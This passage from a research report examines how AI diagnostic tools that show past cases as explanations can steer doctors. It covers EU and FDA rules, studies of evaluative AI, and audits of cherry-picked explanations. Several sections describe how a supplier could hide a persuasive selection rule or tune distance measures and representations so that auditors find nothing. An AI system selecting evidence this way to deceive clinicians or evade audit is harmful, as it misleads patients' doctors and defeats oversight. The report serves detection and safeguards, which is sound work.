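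Lawyers also disagree about intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as banning purposefully manipulative techniques only if the provider or the user organisation intends to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reads them as applying even if nobody intends harm, unless the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The word "purposefully" in the Act gives some support to the first reading, while the reference to a technique's effect favours the second. A regulator could avoid part of the dispute by calling the hidden rule deceptive, since the Forum reports that deceptive techniques can fall under the ban without intent to deceive.

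The ban would apply much more clearly to a supplier who steered doctors towards its own expensive treatment than to one with an accurate model and good intentions. It is uncertain whether the ban would cover the well-meaning supplier at all.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, as many diagnostic tools do. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

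A doctor using hidden persuasive support still chooses the diagnosis and can formally override the system. But the doctor can't interpret a pair of examples correctly without knowing how the system picked them, or guard against relying too much on a prediction without knowing that there is one. Hiding the selection rule therefore seems to conflict with Article 14 more clearly than with the ban in Article 5, and Article 14 doesn't require proof of harm.

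It is less certain that disclosure would solve the problem. A supplier could describe the rule in its instructions, offer some training, and claim that doctors have all they need. Article 14 does not specify how prominent the explanation must be or set a minimum share of the model's errors that doctors must catch.

The duty also doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which would normally include diagnostic devices.

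### The American test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA explains how it applies this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026.

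Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so the FDA can regulate a chest X-ray tool as a device however it selects its examples. The test matters for a tool that works from written records, such as one that shows two past patients whose symptoms and history resemble the new patient's.

With a hidden persuasive rule, the doctor could read both records in full and still not know the basis for the advice, because the tool never shows the prediction behind it. Such a tool would probably fail the test. The supplier might object that the tool only displays similar cases and makes no recommendation. That objection would be hard to defend if the tool was designed to pick cases that support a prediction, but the guidance doesn't appear to address advice given through selected cases, so the outcome is uncertain.

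If the tool failed the test, it would still be legal but would lose the exemption. The FDA could then require evidence that it is safe and effective, as it can for the X-ray tool. If the evidence were a study of how accurately doctors diagnose with the tool's help, the persuasive rule might well look better than the neutral one, as it did with crowdworkers. The FDA would see the drawback only if the study reported results separately for the cases the model got wrong.

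## Safeguards: evidence for every option, fixed rules and audits

A supplier who doesn't want to steer doctors can change what the tool shows, or commit to a selection rule that outsiders can check. Researchers have studied both, but mostly with laypeople or in simulations, and rarely with tools that use past cases as explanations.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller calls his alternative to recommendations "evaluative AI". The doctor names a diagnosis, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it. The doctor can then ask for the same kind of evidence about another diagnosis.

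Miller's sketch of a skin cancer tool lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. If the doctor chooses basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. Miller mentions that such a tool could also show similar past cases as evidence.

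Most explanations of a prediction give reasons for the predicted answer and against the alternatives. An evaluative tool also has to give reasons against the most likely answer and for the less likely ones. An evaluative tool that uses past cases would therefore show a close match from each plausible diagnosis, which is neutral support applied to a shortlist. The shortlist can still steer the doctor, who may never ask about a diagnosis the tool didn't highlight.

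Miller bases the idea on research into how experts decide. He cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A justification shows only the nearest example with the predicted label, so it leaves out the evidence against that label.

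He also concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative tools will probably take more effort to use. He recommends these tools for infrequent, important decisions where the person has time to explore.

### Scoring one piece of evidence

To sort features into evidence for and against, a tool needs a way to score them. Weight of evidence is a measure that compares how common a feature is under one hypothesis with how common it is under the alternatives:

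weight = ln(P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | alternatives))

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero does neither. Suppose that 60 percent of patients with pneumonia have a shadow low in the lung, compared with 15 percent of other patients. Suppose also that 25 percent of patients with pneumonia have no fever, compared with 75 percent of the others. For a patient with a shadow and no fever, the weights for pneumonia are:

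- shadow: ln(0.60 / 0.15) = +1.39
- no fever: ln(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10

They add up to +0.29, which slightly favours pneumonia. Adding them is valid only if the two features are independent, both among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it, but real symptoms often occur together.

The total doesn't account for how common pneumonia is. A weight of +0.29 multiplies the odds by about 4/3. If half of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, this patient's chance of having it rises from 50 to 57 percent, but if one in twenty has it, the chance rises only from 5 to just under 7 percent. A doctor who sees the weights therefore also needs to know how common the disease is.

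*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) adds a factor for how important the person thinks each feature is. A dermatologist who notices that the model has given a high weight to dense hair on the skin can set the factor for hair to zero. This is harder with a pair of images, because the screen doesn't show that hair made the two images a close match.

### Fewer errors followed, more right answers rejected

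Le and colleagues tested this kind of display on 302 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, using six facts about each house, such as its age, location and construction quality. The model was wrong about six of the houses, but participants didn't know how many.

One group saw the price the model predicted and the weights for that price. The other two groups did not see the prediction: one saw the same weights as the first group, and the other saw the weights for all three prices. As before, participants who did not see the prediction counted as following it if they gave the same answer as the model.

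| What people saw | Followed wrong predictions | Rejected right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. People scored best when they saw evidence for all three prices, and they took about as long as they did with a recommendation.

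Showing evidence for every price also helped people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. The odds of following a right prediction were 2.7 times the odds of following a wrong one, compared with 1.6 times when people saw the recommendation. Simply hiding the prediction did not have this effect, and the ratio was only 1.2. In their written comments, people in a follow-up study often ignored the evidence when they couldn't tell which price it referred to.

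The benefit of showing evidence for every price depends on how often the model is wrong. It led people to reject 6.6 percentage points more of the right predictions and 20.6 points more of the wrong ones than the recommendation did. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right price, the recommendation would produce more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76 percent of the time. Most medical tools would have to be more accurate than that, so a hospital might accept lower overall accuracy for a better chance of catching the model's errors.

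The follow-up study asked 95 people to explain their answers in writing. They used the evidence more when they saw it for all three prices, and some noticed that two prices were almost equally well supported. But for one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, though the actual price was high. Showing evidence for every option can't protect people when the evidence is misleading, and neutral support has the same problem when the neighbours in the model's representation are misleading.

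### A separate test finds no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement. 375 people in Germany each read descriptions of four individuals, with 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work, and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. The evidence consisted of bar charts and short texts showing which characteristics counted for and against a high income.

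| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. The evaluative group had the worst average, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). With only four estimates per person, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

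People in the evaluative group had to click one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. Of the 91 participants, 57 opened both every time. The others made at least some estimates without seeing all the evidence, whereas Le and colleagues had put it on the screen from the start. But unopened evidence can't fully explain why the evaluative group did not do significantly better than people without AI, because the group that saw all the evidence automatically didn't either.

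The model's accuracy may also matter. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in his sample, while the housing model was wrong half the time. At 75 percent accuracy, a display that makes people more sceptical of the model could lead them to lose about as many right answers as they gain. Kornowicz did not report separately on the cases the model got wrong, so people may have caught more of its errors without scoring better overall.

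Experts working under time pressure may also need more than evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for time-critical medical decisions. A summary of the relevant information did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy, but a summary with a recommendation improved decisions compared with no AI. The paper suggests that a conflicting recommendation challenges people's first idea, while a summary lets them pick out whatever supports it. This fits Miller's view that evaluative AI is for decisions where people have time to explore, but it also means that removing the recommendation can remove a useful challenge to their first idea.

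### Clinicians who could check for themselves

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a tool for assessing babies at risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder. The tool estimates the risk from a three-minute video. Three clinicians used it with nine infants, and the team showed them the estimate only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

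At first, the clinicians saw a single number. For the second infant it was 1 percent, although they had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them asked whether she could see what the model had based it on.

The developers had expected to need technical explanations of the model. Then they watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until all three saw the same sign. The developers then built a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch of video, so clinicians could find the suspicious moments and watch them again.

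For the eighth infant, the model estimated a 76 percent risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the baby's movements, which gave a poor result. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The graph directs attention to selected moments, as a selection rule does to selected cases, but the clinicians can also replay the rest of the video, and they had formed their own view before seeing the estimate. Both features would be easy to copy in an X-ray tool.

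Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted the predictions once they could compare them with their own assessments. The study doesn't show that this trust was deserved, because it did not test whether the tool made diagnoses more accurate. Its sample of nine infants was almost certainly too small for such a test.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes EvaSkan, a skin cancer application that is the closest thing to an evaluative tool built on past cases. The user uploads an image and selects one of seven diagnoses. The application marks features in the image and, for each one, gives its weight for or against that diagnosis and shows five training images with the same feature. These images help the user see what the model has detected, especially when the feature has no name. The weights come from the calculation that classifies the image, not from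 a separate explanation of it. On 140 test images, the best version classified about as well as the ordinary network it was built from. No published study has tested EvaSkan with users, and someone still has to decide which five images to show.

### Making a set of examples more representative

The five images could be typical of the feature or all unusual in the same way. *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed showing typical examples together with "criticisms", which are cases that the typical ones represent badly. The method first picks a small set of examples whose distribution is close to that of the whole dataset. It then looks for criticisms where the two distributions still differ most.

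On the number line used earlier, the pneumonia case at 0.70 could be the typical example, and the one at 0.95 could appear beside it, labelled "unusual". Persuasive support shows the case at 0.95 without that label.

A fixed set of typical and unusual examples doesn't depend on the predicted label, so it can't favour the prediction for a particular patient. But it may contain nothing similar to that patient's X-ray. It would work better as background for the nearest examples than as a replacement for them.

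The display could also say how common each class is. Suppose four of the five archived cases nearest to a new X-ray show pneumonia. In an archive with equal numbers of normal and pneumonia cases, this suggests odds of about four to one in favour of pneumonia. In a clinic where one X-ray in twenty shows pneumonia, the odds of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray are one to 19, and the same evidence raises them to four to 19, a probability of about 17 percent. The doctor therefore needs both the count among the nearest cases and the rate in the clinic. A count alone could mislead more than no count, because "four out of five" looks like an 80 percent chance. No study appears to have tested whether people would combine the two numbers correctly.

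In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) tested a related remedy for charts. Each chart showed one country's COVID-19 cases or one company's share price, with a caption calling the country's response one of the most effective or the company one of the best investments. The country or company had actually done slightly worse than average. Some charts also had grey lines for context, usually showing five other countries or companies.

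The study analysed responses from 487 people, who estimated where the highlighted line ranked from 0 to 100. The context lines reduced the average error by 5.3 points for COVID-19 and 3.25 points for shares. Lines chosen to show the spread of the data improved the estimates. Lines for similar countries or companies did not reliably improve them, and in the COVID-19 charts they made the estimates worse than having no context. A country's neighbours can all have done unusually well or badly, so they don't show where it ranks in the world, and nearest-neighbour examples have the same limitation.

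Context lines also raised people's trust in the charts by about half a point on a seven-point scale, even though the captions were misleading. Randomly chosen lines raised trust about as much as carefully chosen ones. An earlier study by the same group found that context lines encouraged scepticism, so the effect on trust may depend on the chart and the question. Still, a supplier could add a few random past cases to a display and gain credibility without making it much more informative.

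### Defining cherry-picking by rank

Better displays don't help if the supplier quietly departs from them. To detect this, an auditor needs a definition of cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines it for counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a case that would have changed the model's prediction, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €5,000 more".

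There are usually many such changes, so the provider needs a procedure for choosing one. The procedure specifies the models and methods that can produce explanations, a score for ranking them (the "utility"), and a way to break ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first under that procedure. This definition does not depend on the provider's motive or on whether the explanation is true.

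In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan, and the model rejects her. Any of these changes would have led to approval:

| Change | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| €1,000 more income, permanent job, one year older | 3 | 1.025 |
| €5,000 more income, permanent job, five years older | 3 | 1.500 |
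| €10,000 more income, male, two years older | 3 | 1.470 |
| €5,000 more income, male, permanent job, five years older | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, the first explanation ranks highest, but it shows that the model uses gender. A lender who reports the second explanation instead is cherry-picking.

The lender can hide this by stating a different rule. Suppose it claims to choose the explanation closest to the applicant, after scaling each feature from 0 to 1. A change of gender or job type then counts as 1, €1,000 as 0.1 and one year of age as 0.2. The second explanation narrowly ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. Distance is a common and sensible way to choose explanations, so an auditor who sees only the stated rule and the result would find nothing wrong, even though the lender deceptively chose the rule after seeing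 the explanations.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tried to detect this kind of selection using different amounts of information. In their simulations, a provider explains predictions about people in a census and secretly avoids explanations that mention sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor with full access has the model, the code, the stated rule and the random seeds, the numbers that make a computer's random choices repeatable. In this simulation, the provider generates ten explanations for each person and claims to report the one with the smallest distance. The auditor can generate the same ten and finds that the provider did not always report the closest. If the provider instead claims to report the explanation with the fewest changes, detection is much harder because many explanations tie. An audit of the first ten people finds no violations, but an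 audit of the first 100 finds eight people for whom another explanation had fewer changes.

If 8 percent of cases would expose the provider, a random sample of ten would include none of them 43 percent of the time. The auditor would need to sample 36 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

An auditor with partial access lacks some of this information. Hinns and colleagues tested the case where the auditor doesn't know the random seeds. They ran the procedure twice for each of 100 choices of seed, once allowing any feature to change and once excluding the sensitive ones, and averaged each run over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the explanations that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because the program stops at the first explanation it finds instead of searching for the best. An auditor who looked only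 for worse explanations would therefore miss many cases of cherry-picking, and might even prefer the cherry-picked set.

An auditor who sees only the explanations can't work out which alternatives the provider had. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable in this situation if the provider could have used any model and any method. An exception arises if the provider claims to use a very simple model. For example, a linear model can't favour high earners of one gender and low earners of the other, so explanations that imply such a pattern disprove the claim.

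Even with full access, an auditor can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but not that the provider tried no other procedures first. Hinns and colleagues therefore argue for limiting the provider's choices in advance. They want providers to disclose every setting, follow a policy for choosing seeds, and state how much computing the search may use. In fields such as banking, they recommend shared standards for the whole procedure, so that no lender can pick a convenient rule.

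### Checking nearest-neighbour examples

The definition of cherry-picking also applies to past cases. Under neutral support, a case's utility is its closeness to the test case, so the tool should show the closest case in each class, and showing any other case counts as cherry-picking.

Detection should be easier than with counterfactuals, because a computer can measure the distance from the test case to every image in the archive. The search needs no random choices and exact ties should be rare, so an auditor with the archive, the representation and a record of what the tool showed can check each display exactly.

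But a supplier can still choose the measure of distance after seeing the results. In the earlier illustration, the first pneumonia example differed from the test case by 0.1 in the lung shadow and 0.5 in the chest outline, and the second by 0.4 and 0.1. If both features count equally, the average differences are 0.30 and 0.25, so the second example is closer. If the shadow counts for 90 percent, which a doctor could also defend, the averages are 0.14 and 0.37, so the first is closer.

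With neural networks, the supplier has even more freedom. It could train several representations with different seeds, sizes or sets of human judgements and keep the one whose neighbours best support its predictions. It could also remove inconvenient cases from the archive. An auditor who received only the final representation and archive would find every display correct.

The definition also doesn't cover whether the stated rule is fair. Hinns and colleagues assume a sound procedure and ask whether the provider followed it. A provider who states the persuasive rule and always follows it isn't cherry-picking by this definition, although the display still pushes doctors towards the prediction. An audit therefore has to examine the rule as well as compliance with it.

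One simple check is to keep the X-ray and the representation the same, reverse the predicted label, and run the selection again. Neutral support returns the same two examples because it doesn't use the label, while persuasive support returns a different pair. The check requires access to the software, but no human participants or knowledge of the supplier's intentions.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for language models by giving a model matching requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects, because uneven treatment is often hard to notice in a single answer. Training a small model to treat the two sides alike raised its score for balanced wording from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its score for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The training had to reward both balance and helpfulness, since a model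 can look balanced by being equally evasive with everyone.

Another language model gave these scores, and the training concerned wording and helpfulness rather than the choice of past cases. The results are therefore only weak evidence that similar training would make a model select examples fairly. A tool that uses exact nearest neighbours doesn't need such training, but it could matter if hospitals start to use language models to find and summarise similar patients.

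### A protocol for a diagnostic tool

The following steps combine these remedies for an X-ray tool. Researchers have tested several of the parts, but not the protocol as a whole.

| Step | What the supplier does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and publish the rule | Before the tool is in use, states the archive, representation, distance measure, number of examples and method for breaking ties. By default, the tool shows the nearest case from each plausible class. | Laypeople have tested neutral support. The case for fixing the procedure comes from simulations with counterfactuals by Hinns and colleagues. |
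| Log what the tool showed | Records each test case, predicted label and set of examples, with the versions of the model and archive. | Recalculation exposed some cherry-picked counterfactuals. An audit of past-case displays is untested. |
| Let users request other examples | Offers the next-nearest cases, typical cases and close matches from other diagnoses. | In the study by Kornowicz, 63 percent opened all the evidence every time, and accuracy did not improve. Requests for extra X-rays are untested as a safeguard. |
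| Test on the model's errors | Measures how often doctors follow wrong predictions and reject right ones, and compares this with their unaided decisions. | Le and colleagues measured both with laypeople judging house prices. The 2023 X-ray study did not report them. |

Publishing the rule lets readers who understand it allow for how the examples were selected, but many people won't do so, so the default display has to work for someone who never reads the notice. It also has to work for people who don't ask to see more. If more than a third of users don't open everything available, the display shouldn't hide a close match with a different diagnosis behind a button.

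The supplier could deposit the model, archive and code with a regulator or hospital before testing begins, to make the rule harder to change later. The deposit would not reveal how many versions the supplier had already tried. A shared standard for representations and archives would limit the supplier's freedom to try different versions, though it could delay improvements.

The log should include what the user requested and the final diagnosis, so that an auditor can check whether some displays are followed by unusually many mistakes. It would also contain patients' data, so outside auditors would need controlled access.

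The test on errors needs deliberately chosen cases. A hospital needs roughly 100 wrong predictions to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often doctors catch them. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would take about 3,200 ordinary X-rays to produce that many. The hospital can instead collect known errors and mix them with correct predictions, as researchers did in the housing study. It then has to adjust the overall accuracy to the model's normal error rate, because a test with many errors favours displays that make people sceptical.

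Overall accuracy can also hide a shift towards one diagnosis. Suppose doctors read 100 X-rays with pneumonia and 100 without. Without the tool, they find 80 of the pneumonia cases and raise 20 false alarms. If they find 90 with the tool but raise 30 false alarms, they are right 160 times out of 200 either way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment in which 290 people worked either without AI or with one of four types of support, separately measures how well people tell the two kinds of case apart and how readily they answer "yes". A hospital could measure both in its own doctors, comparing the neutral display, the persuasive display and a plain recommendation on the same set of model errors.
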